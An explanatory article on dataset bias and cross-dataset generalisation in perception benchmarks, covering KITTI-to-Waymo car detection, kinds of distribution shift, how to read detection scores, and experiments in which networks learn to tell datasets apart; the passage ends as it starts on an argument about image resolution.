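# Cross-dataset generalisation and dataset bias in benchmarks for AI perception systems

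## What do dataset bias and cross-dataset generalisation mean?

A perception system is software that turns sensor readings into a description of what they show, such as boxes around the cars in a street scene, a diagnosis from an X-ray or a transcript of speech. Engineers usually train such a system on part of a labelled dataset and score it on the rest. Cross-dataset generalisation is how well the system maintains that score on data that other people collected elsewhere, often with different equipment. Dataset bias is a common reason for a drop in the score. The term covers systematic differences between a dataset and the part of the world it represents, which can arise when people choose, record or label the data.

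KITTI is a dataset that researchers in automated driving have long used to compare their methods. Its makers drove around the German city of Karlsruhe by day and in clear weather, recording with cameras and a LiDAR, a sensor that measures distance with laser pulses and returns a cloud of 3D points. In *Train in Germany, Test in The USA*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2020) trained a LiDAR-based car detector called PointRCNN on KITTI and ran it, unchanged, on data that the company Waymo had recorded in Phoenix, Mountain View and San Francisco. On the easiest cases, cars in full view within 30 metres, it scored 11.9 out of 100 for its 3D boxes, compared with 82.5 on KITTI. The same detector trained on Waymo's data scored 85.3 on Waymo.

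Wang and colleagues traced most of the loss to the size of the cars, although Waymo's data also differed in weather, time of day and laser equipment. The best-selling vehicle in the United States at the time was a five-metre pickup, while in Germany it was the four-metre Volkswagen Golf. The detectors tended to draw boxes the size of the cars in their training data.

Training a model on KITTI and testing it on Waymo without further training is a cross-dataset evaluation, written KITTI → Waymo. KITTI is the source dataset and Waymo is the target dataset.

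### What a random split measures

KITTI's own test scores could not have revealed this. Castro, Walker and Glocker (2020), in *Causality matters in medical imaging*, describe how developers usually split their data into a training set, a validation set for monitoring progress, and a test set that they leave alone until training is over. Testing this way can expose a model that has merely memorised its training items, but not one that relies on a peculiarity of the whole collection, because a random split puts that peculiarity into every part. For example, a detector that has learned the size of Karlsruhe's cars will still score well on KITTI's test set, because those cars are from Karlsruhe too.

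Let x be an input (an image, a point cloud), y its label, and P_S(x, y) the distribution from which the source data came. The average error on a random held-out sample estimates the expected error under P_S, and a larger test set only makes that estimate more precise. A user in Phoenix needs the expected error under another distribution, P_T, which the source data alone cannot bound. *Environment and Distribution Shift*, a textbook chapter, gives an extreme example in which the pictures stay the same but the labels "cat" and "dog" are swapped. A classifier that was perfect before the swap is now always wrong, and the swap cannot be detected from the inputs because they haven't changed. Bounding the error under P_T therefore requires an assumption, from outside the source data, about how P_S and P_T are related.

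The chapter also describes an unnamed company that trained a roadside detector using images from a game engine. The detector did very well on test images from the engine but failed badly in a real car. The engine had drawn every roadside with the same simple texture, and the detector had learned to recognise that texture. Researchers use the term shortcut for a feature like this, which is predictive inside the dataset but not outside it. The engine's test images were in-distribution, meaning that they came from the same distribution as the training data, while the images from the real car were out-of-distribution.

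### Three kinds of distribution shift

One can split the joint distribution of inputs and labels in two ways:

P(x, y) = P(x) · P(y | x) = P(y) · P(x | y)

The standard kinds of distribution shift take their names from the piece that changes.

Under covariate shift, the distribution of inputs P(x) changes while P(y | x) stays the same, so any given input would still get the same label. *Bias Assessment and Data Drift Detection in Medical Image Analysis* (Dombrowski, Prenner and Kainz, 2024) gives the example of a hospital that buys scanners from another manufacturer. Another example is a car that drives at night with a model trained only on daylight images. Accuracy can fall even though the correct labels are unchanged, because a model fitted to finite data may do well where training inputs were plentiful and badly where they were sparse. The textbook correction is to weight each training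 example by P_T(x) / P_S(x), so that inputs common in the target count for more. But KITTI contains no night scenes, so P_S(x) is zero for them and no reweighting of KITTI can make up for their absence.

Label shift, or prevalence shift, is a change in P(y) with P(x | y) fixed: each class looks as it did before, but the classes are more or less common. Breast imaging offers a stark case. In *Multi-site validation of an interpretable model to analyze breast masses*, 36 of the 78 test cases from Duke were malignant, 27 of 103 at Emory, and 447 of 449 in a dataset called iCAD. Suppose a classifier catches 90% of malignant masses and wrongly flags 10% of benign ones, wherever it runs. At Duke's prevalence, 89% of the masses it flags would be malignant. At Emory's the figure drops to 76%, and in iCAD it is practically 100%, all with the same classifier. (The real sites differed in more than prevalence: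 Emory's patients were younger than Duke's and iCAD's older. Shifts seldom come one at a time.)

Concept shift is a change in P(y | x), so the same input now has a different correct label. Dombrowski and colleagues mention certain hazy patches on chest X-rays, which a radiologist might have labelled bacterial pneumonia before 2020 and COVID-19 pneumonia afterwards.

At least two of these shifts affected the German detector in America at once. American cars are bigger, which changes the point clouds and therefore P(x). LiDAR also captures a car from only one side, so the detector has to estimate from its training examples how far the box extends behind the visible surface. The same few points on a rear bumper imply a longer car in Phoenix than in Karlsruhe, so P(y | x) changes too.

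Comparing P(y | x) between two datasets requires inputs that occur in both, but no two drives return the same point cloud. *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts* (2026) proposes first matching the two sets of inputs by optimal transport (roughly, moving one distribution onto the other with the least total movement), then comparing the labels across matched pairs. Theorists are therefore still working out exactly what to measure, even though the rough distinction between covariate and concept shift has been in textbooks for years.

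### Where the bias comes from

The term "shift" describes a difference between two datasets but not its cause. In *Unbiased Look at Dataset Bias* (2011), Torralba and Efros trained object recognisers on six popular image datasets, found that most did markedly worse on the other datasets, and named four likely causes.

Selection bias comes from which scenes are included in a dataset. One dataset has many street scenes, another has many nature scenes, and a keyword search returns only certain types of picture. KITTI also has selection bias because it was recorded in a single city.

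Capture bias comes from the way people take pictures. Photographers tend to put the object in the middle, and when Torralba and Efros searched the web for images of mugs, nearly every mug had its handle on the right. *A Deeper Look at Dataset Bias* (Tommasi, Patricia and colleagues, 2015) also counts the recording device as a source of capture bias, so the term covers differences between cameras, scanners and lasers.

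Category bias, or label bias, arises because words are vague and annotators differ. One annotator may label as "grass" what another labels as "lawn". Driving datasets also differ in how many types of object they distinguish. Waymo has 4, KITTI has 8, and nuScenes, a dataset from Boston and Singapore, has 23.

Negative set bias is the least obvious of the four, and in 2011 it had received the least attention. A classifier learns to recognise boats from pictures with boats and pictures without them, and the pictures without boats are its only information about the rest of the world. Nearly every photograph of a boat also shows water. Unless the collection includes many pictures of rivers, lakes and open sea without boats, training does not penalise a classifier that just responds to water.

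Tommasi and colleagues associate capture bias mainly with shifts in P(x), and category and negative set bias mainly with shifts in P(y | x). The pairing is loose, but it matters in practice because a better image representation might compensate for a change of camera, whereas it cannot correct a dataset's definition of a category. Torralba and Efros remark that if a dataset's only cars are racing cars seen from behind, no reasonable algorithm will learn from it that a family saloon seen from the side is also a car.

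### Biased relative to what?

Whether a dataset is biased depends on what it is used for. KITTI may be a perfectly good record of what a driver meets around Karlsruhe on a clear day, but it is useless as a record of San Francisco at night. Torralba and Efros argue that it makes little sense to call a picture of the visual world unbiased without saying who is looking and for what purpose, since a bird moves through a different visual world from a person. For their own tests, they chose the surroundings that people typically encounter and the task of detecting common objects in them.

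Fixing the observer and the task still doesn't make the bias measurable. Dombrowski and colleagues call a dataset unbiased if its joint distribution of inputs and labels matches that of the real world. This definition is sensible, but nobody can apply it directly, because comparing a dataset with the real world requires a sample of the real world, and that sample is another dataset with its own biases.

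Researchers can compare datasets with each other. If two datasets faithfully represented the same part of the world, a model trained on one would perform equally well on the other, and a network could not learn to tell which of the two an image came from. Liu and He (2024) ran this second test on modern collections in *A Decade's Battle on Dataset Bias*. A drop in performance between datasets therefore means that at least one of them is unrepresentative, but doesn't show which. Good transfer is weaker evidence that both are representative, because two datasets can share a flaw. For example, two collections of web photographs that both centre objects in the frame can agree closely with each other and still differ from what a robot's camera records.

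Social bias differs from dataset bias in that it concerns the treatment of groups of people, by gender or race for instance, and can exist within a single dataset. Liu and He illustrate the difference with a dataset of indoor furniture, which is mostly free of social bias but extremely unrepresentative of the world. The two overlap in practice when, for example, a few hospitals in one region supply all the scans in a dataset. This is selection bias, and the patients left out may well get worse diagnoses. Medical authors also often use "bias" for any gap in a model's performance between subgroups, as Dombrowski and colleagues do, so readers need to check which meaning is intended.

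### How to read a detection score

Scores for object detectors are based on intersection over union (IoU), which is the overlap of the predicted and true boxes divided by the total area or volume they cover. For example, a detector trained on smaller cars might place a box of 4 × 1.8 × 1.5 m entirely inside the true box of a pickup 5 m long, 2 m wide and 1.8 m high. The overlap is 10.8 m³ and the two boxes together cover 18 m³, so the IoU is 0.60. Seen from above, ignoring height, the IoU is 7.2 / 10 = 0.72.

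A benchmark then sets the minimum overlap for a detection to count as correct. Oksuz, Cam and colleagues (2018), in *Localization Recall Precision (LRP)*, give 0.5 as the typical value, but Wang and colleagues followed KITTI in requiring 0.7 for cars. At 0.7, the pickup counts as found from above but missed in 3D. Their results show the same pattern, with KITTI → Waymo scoring 45.2 from above and 11.9 in 3D.

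Precision is the share of predicted boxes that are correct, and recall is the share of real objects that the detector finds. The miss rate is 1 minus recall. All three depend on how confident a prediction must be before it counts. Suppose a test set contains four cars and the detector returns five boxes. The table lists the boxes in order of confidence, and each row counts all boxes down to that point.

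| Confidence | IoU with a true car | Precision / recall at IoU 0.5 | Precision / recall at IoU 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.85 | 1.00 / 0.25 | 1.00 / 0.25 |
| 0.90 | 0.60 (the pickup) | 1.00 / 0.50 | 0.50 / 0.25 |
| 0.80 | 0 | 0.67 / 0.50 | 0.33 / 0.25 |
| 0.60 | 0.75 | 0.75 / 0.75 | 0.50 / 0.50 |
| 0.40 | 0 | 0.60 / 0.75 | 0.40 / 0.50 |

Average precision (AP) is the area under the curve of precision against recall. With four cars, each one found adds a quarter to recall, so AP is the average of the precision at each find, with zero for any car never found. At the 0.5 threshold that gives (1.00 + 1.00 + 0.75 + 0) / 4, or 69 on a scale of 100, with a miss rate of 25% when all the boxes are counted. At 0.7 it gives (1.00 + 0.50 + 0 + 0) / 4, or 38, with a miss rate of 50%. The detector's output is the same in both columns, but AP falls by 31 points because one box is too small to meet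 the 0.7 threshold.

A low AP can mean that the detector missed cars or that it found them but drew inaccurate boxes, and these are very different failures for a vehicle about to brake. To distinguish them, Wang and colleagues tested detectors on KITTI at progressively lower overlap thresholds. Below about 0.4, detectors trained on other datasets did as well as the one trained on KITTI. For detection on Waymo after training on KITTI, replacing the sizes of the detected boxes with the true sizes, while leaving position and rotation unchanged, raised AP from 11.9 to 77.1.

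AP also depends on how hard the target dataset is, so the choice of comparison matters. On Lyft, a dataset from Palo Alto, PointRCNN scored 87.3 in 3D when trained on Lyft but 38.2 when trained on nuScenes. The nuScenes-trained detector scored almost the same, 38.1, on nuScenes itself, where sparse laser data make detection difficult, so comparing only its two scores would hide the loss in transfer.

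## How far does performance fall on another dataset?

The loss varies a great deal between pairs of datasets, and KITTI → Waymo is only one pair. The 2011 study by Torralba and Efros covers thirty. It used six datasets with boxes around cars and people: SUN09, LabelMe, PASCAL VOC 2007 (PASCAL), ImageNet, Caltech-101 and MSRC. The study set two tasks for each kind of object. In classification, the model picks out the images that contain, say, a car, and in detection it finds the box around each car.

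They used one standard method for each task, so that only the data varied. The classifier counted how often certain small patches recurred in an image, and the detector used the directions of edges. They trained each classifier on 500 examples with the object and 2,000 without it, and each detector on 100 with and 1,000 without, so larger datasets had no advantage. Neural networks have since replaced both methods, and the absolute scores mean little now, but the differences between scores are still informative. The table shows AP for classifying cars.

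| Trained on | SUN09 | LabelMe | PASCAL | ImageNet | Caltech-101 | MSRC | Mean of other five |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SUN09 | **28.2** | 29.5 | 16.3 | 14.6 | 16.9 | 21.9 | 19.8 |
| LabelMe | 14.7 | **34.0** | 16.7 | 22.9 | 43.6 | 24.5 | 24.5 |
| PASCAL | 10.1 | 25.5 | **35.2** | 43.9 | 44.2 | 39.4 | 32.6 |
| ImageNet | 11.4 | 29.6 | 36.0 | **57.4** | 52.3 | 42.7 | 34.4 |
| Caltech-101 | 7.5 | 31.1 | 19.5 | 33.1 | **96.9** | 42.1 | 26.7 |
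| MSRC | 9.3 | 27.0 | 24.9 | 32.6 | 40.3 | **68.4** | 26.8 |

The bold figures come from training and testing on the same dataset. They average 53.4, while the other thirty average 27.5, a loss of 48%. Torralba and Efros remark that a loss of that size would turn the winner of the PASCAL competition into one of its worst entries.

Two weak datasets, Caltech-101 and MSRC, account for some of this drop. Torralba and Efros thought the field should have retired Caltech-101 years earlier, and MSRC also did very poorly. But without these two datasets, the mean still falls 42%, from 38.7 to 22.6.

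Car detection gave a wider spread. The detector trained on Caltech-101 went from a perfect 100 on its own test set to 22.2 on the others, a loss of 78%, while the one trained on PASCAL went from 62.1 to 59.4, a loss of only 4%. (Over all six, the mean fell from 72.4 to 44.8. That is 38%, although the paper prints 48%.)

### Along the row or down the column

All these percentages compare a model's score on its own test set with its scores on other datasets, along one row of the table. As with nuScenes → Lyft, the difficulty of the target dataset can distort this comparison. The "person" classifier trained on PASCAL scored 20.7 on PASCAL and averaged 27.1 on the other five datasets, a "drop" of −31%. People are much harder to classify in PASCAL than in Caltech-101 and MSRC.

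The alternative is to read down a column, comparing the foreign model with a native one, trained on the target dataset itself. Calderon, Porat and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring the Robustness of NLP Models to Domain Shifts*, work out the relation between the two measures for language tasks, and it carries over to images unchanged. Write AP(S → T) for the score of a model trained on source S and tested on target T. Then:

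row drop = AP(S → S) − AP(S → T)

column drop = AP(T → T) − AP(S → T)

The "person" classifier trained on PASCAL scored 20.7 on PASCAL and 50.5 on MSRC, where the classifier trained on MSRC scored 78.4. The row drop is 20.7 − 50.5 = −29.8 points, which looks like a gain, but the column drop is 78.4 − 50.5 = 27.9 points, a substantial loss. The row drop minus the column drop is AP(S → S) − AP(T → T), here −57.7, which only reflects how much harder PASCAL is than MSRC for a classifier trained and tested on the same dataset.

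The row drop can also overstate the loss from training on a different dataset. In the table above, the ImageNet classifier falls from 57.4 on its own test set to 36.0 on PASCAL, a row drop of 21.4 points. But the classifier trained on PASCAL scores only 35.2 on that same test set, so training on ImageNet instead did not lower the score.

The row drop helps readers of a published score judge how much of it to expect on other datasets. The column drop estimates how much performance is lost by having no training data from the target, which is closer to what people usually mean when they say a model fails to generalise. Measuring it requires enough labelled target data to train a native model, which a developer about to enter a new city may not have.

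PASCAL's drop is 20% rather than 4% by this measure. Its car detector averaged 59.4 on the other five datasets, whereas the five native detectors averaged 74.5, a column drop of 15.1 points. That is still the smallest drop of the six.

Column drops also have a weakness, because a native model can exploit the target dataset's peculiarities. A detector that scores 100 on Caltech-101 has probably learned something about how that dataset presents its cars. A foreign detector hasn't, so part of its column drop would not appear when detecting cars on real roads.

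In a full grid, where every dataset serves as both source and target, the average row drop equals the average column drop. For car classification, both are 25.9 points. The choice between them matters for single pairs, and matters a lot when a study tests only on targets picked for their difficulty. Calderon and colleagues examined more than 14,000 shifts between domains, such as from book reviews to airline reviews, and found that a large row drop often came from moving to a harder domain.

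Percentages cause a further problem. Tommasi and colleagues point out that a 75% drop from an AP of 100 means something different from a 75% drop from 25. They proposed a score that depends on the difference in points:

CD = 1 / (1 + exp(−(Self − Mean others) / 100))

A value of 0.5 means no difference, and higher values mean more bias. The score is described as running from 0 to 1, but it cannot exceed 0.73 because AP cannot exceed 100. It is still a row measure, so an easy target can hide a loss. Reporting all three scores, S → S, T → T and S → T, is more informative.

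### Changing the pictures without cars

To measure negative set bias, Torralba and Efros trained a car detector on each of six datasets. They tested each detector on cars from its own dataset, but took the examples without cars (the negatives) from all six. They kept the number of negatives the same, so chance performance did not change.

Car detectors trained on SUN09, LabelMe and PASCAL lost 20%, 18% and 16% of their AP when tested with pooled negatives, even though the test cars still came from the dataset each was trained on. The detectors evidently misclassified some of the new negatives as cars. Person detectors lost 22%, 15% and 21%. ImageNet's detectors did slightly better with the pooled negatives, which Torralba and Efros attribute to the variety of negatives in ImageNet itself. Results for Caltech-101 did not change and those for MSRC changed only slightly, probably because their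 objects are so easy to find that the negatives hardly matter.

Performance still fell across datasets when Tommasi and colleagues used better image features in 2015, taken from a neural network trained on ImageNet. They trained cow classifiers with 30 images of cows per dataset and 1,000 negatives. The classifier trained on MSRCORID lost 76% of its AP on other datasets, but only 38% when the test negatives also came from MSRCORID. For SUN, the same change reduced the loss from 67% to 31%. Roughly half of the loss in these two cases therefore came from unfamiliar backgrounds and objects rather than unfamiliar cows. However, a classifier trained on ETH80, a collection of isolated objects, lost over 90% with either set of negatives.

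The same features almost eliminated the drop in performance for cars between ETH80 and MSRCORID. ETH80 → MSRCORID reached 93.5, even though ETH80's cars are toys. The features did little for cows because cows bend and vary more than cars do.

### Bias in a detector's design

A detector can also pick up a dataset's peculiarities through its designers' choices. Researchers who compete on the same benchmark for years choose box shapes, image scales and training settings that work there. Hasan, Liao and colleagues (2020), in *Generalizable Pedestrian Detection*, tested whether such choices transfer. They trained specialised pedestrian detectors and general object detectors on CityPersons, recorded in 27 cities in and around Germany, and tested them on the Caltech pedestrian dataset (not Caltech-101), filmed from a car in Los Angeles.

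Their measure is the miss rate, averaged over settings that allow between one false alarm per hundred images and one per image. Lower is better. The table covers pedestrians at least 50 pixels tall and at least 65% visible.

| Detector | CityPersons → CityPersons | CityPersons → Caltech | Caltech → Caltech |
|---|---|---|---|
| BGCNet (specialised) | 8.8 | 10.2 | 4.1 |
| CSP (specialised) | 11.0 | 12.1 | 5.0 |
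| ALFNet (specialised) | 12.0 | 17.8 | 6.1 |
| FRCNN, adapted for pedestrians | 15.4 | 21.1 | 8.7 |
| FRCNN without the adaptations | 24.1 | 17.6 | 12.2 |
| Cascade R-CNN (general) | 11.2 | 8.8 | 6.2 |

The last two columns have the same target, so comparing them gives the column drop. Without native training, the miss rates of the four specialised detectors more than doubled. Cascade R-CNN's rose from 6.2 to 8.8, which Hasan and colleagues call comparable, although it is an increase of 42%. The best detector on Caltech also changed, from BGCNet with native training to Cascade R-CNN without it. Both use the same network to extract image features, so the network cannot be the reason.

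The two versions of FRCNN differ only in the pedestrian-specific adaptations, so they make the cleanest comparison. Testing on Caltech, the adaptations cut the miss rate from 12.2 to 8.7 when the detector was also trained on Caltech, but raised it from 17.6 to 21.1 when it was trained on CityPersons. This is good evidence that fitting a design to a benchmark can make it perform worse across datasets, although the adaptations were tested together, so we can't tell which of them raised the miss rate.

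The adaptations helped in the opposite direction, when detectors were trained on Caltech and tested on CityPersons. The adapted version missed 46.9% of pedestrians and the plain one 52.4%. Every detector did badly in this direction, including Cascade R-CNN, a general design, which missed 36.5%. Hasan and colleagues attribute this to the training data. Caltech contains only 1,273 different people and averages fewer than one per image.

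They then trained Cascade R-CNN on CrowdHuman, a set of 15,000 web images with about 23 people in each and no particular connection to driving. On Caltech, whose own training set is poor, it missed 3.4%, little more than half the miss rate of the detector trained on Caltech itself. CSP, the specialised detector, also slightly improved on its native score. But the web-trained Cascade R-CNN did worse than the natively trained one on two datasets with good training sets. It missed 15.1% on CityPersons, compared with 11.2% after native training, and 17.9% on EuroCity Persons, a larger dataset from 31 European cities, compared with 6.9%.

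Even on Caltech the improvement was uneven. The miss rate for heavily occluded people fell from 55.3 to 32.3, presumably because people in crowds often stand in front of one another. For small figures, between 50 and 75 pixels tall, it rose from 7.4 to 11.2. These are often the people furthest from the car, and the headline number does not show that detection of them got worse.

The best results without any training on the target dataset came from training first on Wider Pedestrian, a mixture of surveillance and street images, and then on EuroCity Persons. Cascade R-CNN trained this way had miss rates of 2.5% on Caltech and 9.7% on CityPersons, both lower than when it was trained on the target dataset itself.

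Cascade R-CNN dates from around 2018. In *Pedestrian Detection*, Hasan, Liao and colleagues (2022) replaced its feature extractor with a Swin Transformer, a more recent type of network. The miss rate on CityPersons improved from 11.2 to 9.2, but it was slightly worse in CityPersons → Caltech, at 9.1, and clearly worse in Caltech → CityPersons, at 41.9. They suspect that the transformer's settings were less well tuned, so the result may not apply to transformers in general, but it is another case in which a gain on the home test set did not carry over to a different dataset.

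In *Beyond ImageNet*, Zhang, Ding and Liu (2025) trained eleven small image classifiers from scratch on each of seven datasets. Their results show whether a design suits only certain data, but not how well a trained model transfers to another dataset. TinyNet, whose design came partly from an automated search, ranked third on CIFAR-10, a set of tiny images of common objects, but last on a set of dog breeds, with 29.6% accuracy compared with 63.8% for the best model. All the models shared one training recipe, which may have suited some better than others.

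### Detectors in 2026

Modern detectors still lose a great deal of accuracy on another dataset. In *Towards Robust Cross-Dataset Object Detection Generalization under Domain Specificity*, Chakraborty, Mitra and colleagues (2026) trained a Faster R-CNN detector on each of four datasets and tested each detector on all four. COCO and Objects365 contain varied everyday scenes. Cityscapes and BDD100K are driving datasets, the first from German cities and the second mainly from the United States. When the training and test datasets had different label sets, Chakraborty and colleagues scored only the shared classes. AP here is averaged over IoU thresholds from 0.50 to 0.95, so it is lower than AP at 0.50 alone.

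| Trained on | COCO | Objects365 | Cityscapes | BDD100K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COCO | **37.6** | 4.6 | 20.6 | 13.1 |
| Objects365 | 28.6 | **19.8** | 26.8 | 10.3 |
| Cityscapes | 1.5 | 2.0 | **40.2** | 2.5 |
| BDD100K | 1.9 | 10.2 | 27.5 | **29.8** |

The paper's table labels its columns as training sets, but its discussion describes them as test sets, which would make 27.5 the score for Cityscapes → BDD100K. The direction given above follows the table's header, which agrees with the abstract. That reading is also more plausible, because Cityscapes has only about 3,000 labelled images, all of streets.

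The average score falls from 31.9 on the grid's diagonal, where the training and test datasets are the same, to 12.5 off it. The drops within each column are only approximate, because the diagonal scores cover all of a dataset's classes and the transfer scores cover only the shared ones. That may be why BDD100K → Objects365, which involves a few driving classes, scores higher than COCO → Objects365, which involves dozens of classes.

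The losses also differ by direction. A model trained on BDD100K scores 27.5 on Cityscapes, but one trained on Cityscapes scores 2.5 on BDD100K. BDD100K includes night, rain and snow, while Cityscapes has much less variety. But Cityscapes is also far smaller, so the grid does not show how much of the gap is due to variety and how much to quantity.

In May 2026, Bhowmick, Özeren and colleagues published a fairer comparison in *Generative Texture Diversification of 3D Pedestrians for Robust Autonomous Driving Perception*. They trained YOLOv7 detectors to find pedestrians, using 6,000 frames from either KITTI or BDD100K and starting from random weights each time. At an IoU threshold of 0.5, the detector trained on BDD100K scored 64.1 on KITTI, while the one trained on KITTI scored 11.1 on BDD100K.

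KITTI is also the easier test set, with a native score of 88.0 compared with 67.3 for BDD100K. Row drops therefore exaggerate the asymmetry, at 3.2 points for the detector trained on BDD100K and 76.9 for the one trained on KITTI. Column drops, which remove the difference in difficulty, are 23.9 and 56.2 points respectively. With the number of frames equal, the detector trained on KITTI still loses more than twice as much. The obvious explanation is that KITTI was recorded in clear daylight in a single city, but Bhowmick and colleagues didn't report scores by weather or time of day, which would have tested this.

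The size of the gap is uncertain. In the same paper, a detector trained on 8,000 BDD100K frames scores 49.0 on KITTI, 15 points lower than the one trained on 6,000, with no explanation. The paper also cites KITTI-360, a later dataset with a similar name, as its reference for KITTI. The asymmetry has the same direction with either score, but the exact figure of 64.1 is unreliable.

### What label mismatch can and cannot explain

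Some of these losses may come from the scoring, because datasets name the same objects differently. *Bridging Annotation Gaps* (2025) reports that Waymo's single "vehicle" class covers five classes in Cityscapes and nine in nuImages, a set of driving images. A detector trained on nuImages might label a police car correctly by that dataset's rules but get no credit on Cityscapes, which has no police car class.

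Two datasets can use the same class name for different things. *ParisLuco3D* (2023) reports that the driving datasets nuScenes and SemanticKITTI both have classes called "road" and "sidewalk", but one counts bike lanes as road and the other counts them as sidewalk. Differences in definition can also change the dimensions of the boxes that annotators draw, which renaming a detector's output classes will not correct.

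Chakraborty and colleagues estimated how much class names matter by scoring their grid a second time. In this open-label version, they replaced each predicted class with the target class closest in meaning, as judged by CLIP, a model trained to match images with text. They kept the original label if no target class was close enough, and they left the boxes unchanged. Every transfer score rose, by 1.2 to 3.6 points, and the average went from 12.5 to 14.8. Mismatched names would explain about an eighth of the gap between native and transfer scores.

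That fraction is provisional because other tables in the paper are inconsistent with the grid. One lists a score of 58.0 for Objects365 → BDD100K after renaming, while the grid lists 13.2. The method also cannot show whether two teams of annotators disagreed about which objects to box, because it only corrects the names on boxes the detector has drawn.

Class names cannot explain the results for pedestrians, because the detector has only one class to choose from. Annotators could still disagree about whether to count a cyclist or a person behind a window, which would lower the score somewhat. But that seems unlikely to explain a drop from 67.3, the native score on BDD100K, to 11.1.

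Objects with the same label can also look different or appear in different places. *BDD100K* (2018), the paper that introduced the dataset, reports that a model trained on Cityscapes failed to recognise American traffic signs. *The Missing Link* (2022) compared cars in BDD100K and COCO and found that the cars were much alike, seen from similar sides and similarly occluded, but their surroundings differed. COCO has cars beside sports fields, whereas BDD100K has only what is visible from a dashboard, a difference that changing the label vocabulary would not remove.

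A low transfer AP can come from a probably harmless difference in class names, such as calling a police car a "car", or from a failure to detect pedestrians. Researchers could distinguish these causes by relabelling a sample of the target images under the source dataset's rules and scoring the same detector again. Neither of the 2026 studies did this.

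## What does it show that a network can tell datasets apart?

Dataset classification requires only images, whereas measuring a drop in performance also requires labelled objects in both datasets. A researcher trains a model to identify which of several datasets a picture came from, then tests it on new pictures from the same datasets. If the datasets were unbiased, the model would do no better than chance.

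Torralba and Efros introduced this test in 2011 as a game, "Name That Dataset". They took 1,000 images from each of 12 datasets and trained a linear classifier on simple image descriptions, such as 32 × 32 pixel thumbnails or counts of edge directions. The best version named the right dataset for 39% of new images, compared with 8% for guessing, and its accuracy was still rising as they added training images. It mostly confused datasets of the same kind, either whole scenes or single objects.

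Some of this was predictable, since one of the 12 datasets consisted of household objects photographed in a laboratory. Torralba and Efros therefore cropped the cars out of five datasets and ran the test again using only those images. Accuracy was 61%, compared with 20% for guessing. Most of Caltech-101's cars appear from the side, ImageNet has many racing cars, and LabelMe's cars are often partly hidden by small objects.

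### The same game with web-scale datasets

Later datasets were far larger, and their makers hoped they would be less biased. Liu and He repeated the game with three of them: YFCC (100 million photographs from the website Flickr), CC (12 million captioned pictures from across the internet) and DataComp (a billion captioned pictures from Common Crawl, an organisation that crawls the web). They trained a network with 27 million parameters on a million images from each. It identified the right dataset for 84.7% of new images, compared with 33.3% for guessing.

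The choice of network made little difference. AlexNet, from 2012, reached 77.8%, and a tiny network with 7,000 parameters reached 72.4%. People did much worse, averaging 45.4%. Liu and He tested 20 volunteers with a background in machine learning, who each classified 100 images and could browse the training images for as long as they liked while classifying.

Liu and He added three more datasets (LAION, ImageNet and WIT, a collection from Wikipedia) and tried all 20 possible sets of three. Accuracy ranged from 62.8% to 92.7%, and fell below 80% only for the four sets that contain both DataComp and LAION. Both datasets consist of Common Crawl images filtered with CLIP to keep those that match their captions, so it makes sense that the two are hard to distinguish.

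Copying another team's collection method does not remove every difference between datasets. ImageNetV2 is a test set intended to replicate exactly how ImageNet's validation images were collected. A classifier trained on 8,000 images from each set correctly identified which set an image came from 81.8% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

### Patterns or memorised images?

A network with millions of parameters can memorise its training images along with their labels, but this would not help it with new images. Liu and He ran a control to show what memorising looks like. They drew three "datasets" at random from YFCC, so that there was no systematic difference between them. The network learned its training set perfectly when each dataset had 1,000 images, but failed to do so when each had 100,000. Even when it had memorised the training set, it scored about 33% on new images, which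 is chance for three datasets.

With the real datasets, the network's accuracy rose from 72.4% with 10,000 training images per dataset to 84.7% with a million, so it must be finding patterns that recur throughout a dataset. The control doesn't show what those patterns are, because three random samples of YFCC match in image size, compression and every other technical respect as well as in subject matter.

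Liu and He also tested a network that had been trained, without labels, to fill in hidden parts of images. They froze it and trained only a linear probe on top, which is a layer that can only take weighted sums of the network's existing features. The probe reached 76.2% accuracy even though the network had been trained only on ImageNet, and 78.4% when the network had been trained on YFCC, CC and DataComp. Training the whole of a similar network on the task gave 82.9%. General-purpose image features evidently contain most of the information needed to identify a dataset, so a model built on them for another task could use a dataset's identity as a shortcut.

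Liu and He also tested the reverse by freezing a network trained only to name the three datasets, then training a linear layer on top of it to recognise ImageNet's 1,000 classes. Its accuracy was 27.7%, compared with 6.7% for a network with random weights and 68.0% for the network that had learned by filling in missing parts of images. Learning to tell datasets apart had therefore helped the network recognise objects, but only modestly.

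### What gives a dataset away?

In *Understanding Bias in Large-Scale Visual Datasets*, Zeng, Yin and Liu (2024) tried to isolate the clues that let a network tell datasets apart. They altered every image to keep one type of information and discard the rest, then trained a new classifier on the altered images. Their training was shorter than Liu and He's, so the baseline score for their results is 82.0%.

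| What the classifier receives | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| The original image | 82.0 |
| Fine detail only (high frequencies) | 79.2 |
| The image after compression and reconstruction by a neural network | 77.4 |
| Outlines of objects | 73.2 |
| Estimated distance of each pixel | 73.1 |
| Coarse structure only (low frequencies) | 70.4 |
| A map of what each pixel shows (wall, sky, building) | 69.8 |
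| A caption one paragraph long | 66.1 |
| A caption one sentence long | 63.8 |
| Boxes around objects, with their names | 61.9 |
| A new image generated from the short caption | 58.1 |
| The same pixels in random order | 52.2 |
| A list of the ImageNet object types present | 52.0 |
| The average colour | 48.5 |

Accuracy in every row is well above the 33.3% expected from guessing. A network given only an image's average colour still scores higher than the volunteers did with the whole picture, mainly because YFCC's photographs are darker. When Zeng and colleagues cut the images into patches of 16 × 16 pixels and shuffled them, accuracy hardly fell, so the network does not need the overall layout of a scene.

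These clues overlap, so their contributions cannot simply be summed. Outlines alone gave 73.1% in one run, and adding named boxes left the score unchanged.

The captions and lists of objects also show how the datasets differ in content. YFCC has many outdoor scenes and groups of people. DataComp has logos, products on plain backgrounds and few people, and CC has some of both. Zeng and colleagues trace these differences to how people collected the images, which makes them forms of selection bias. Flickr's users upload personal photographs, whereas web pages are full of advertisements and graphics. DataComp's makers also favoured images resembling those in ImageNet, which may be why its pictures contain the fewest types of object.

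One weakness, which Zeng and colleagues acknowledge, is that most of the altered versions were produced by neural networks, which have biases from their own training data. Smaller versions of the networks that drew the boxes, outlines and distances gave nearly the same results, which is reassuring but doesn't rule out an effect from those biases.

### The resolution objection

Saleknia and Sabokrou (2026) argue in *What Are We Really Measuring?* that the classifiers mostly detect image size. DataComp has many pictures about 100 pixels across, while 640 pixels is a common size in CC. A network needs inputs of one size, usually 224 × 224, so the software enlarges small pictures and shrinks large ones. Both operations leave faint traces that depend on the original size.

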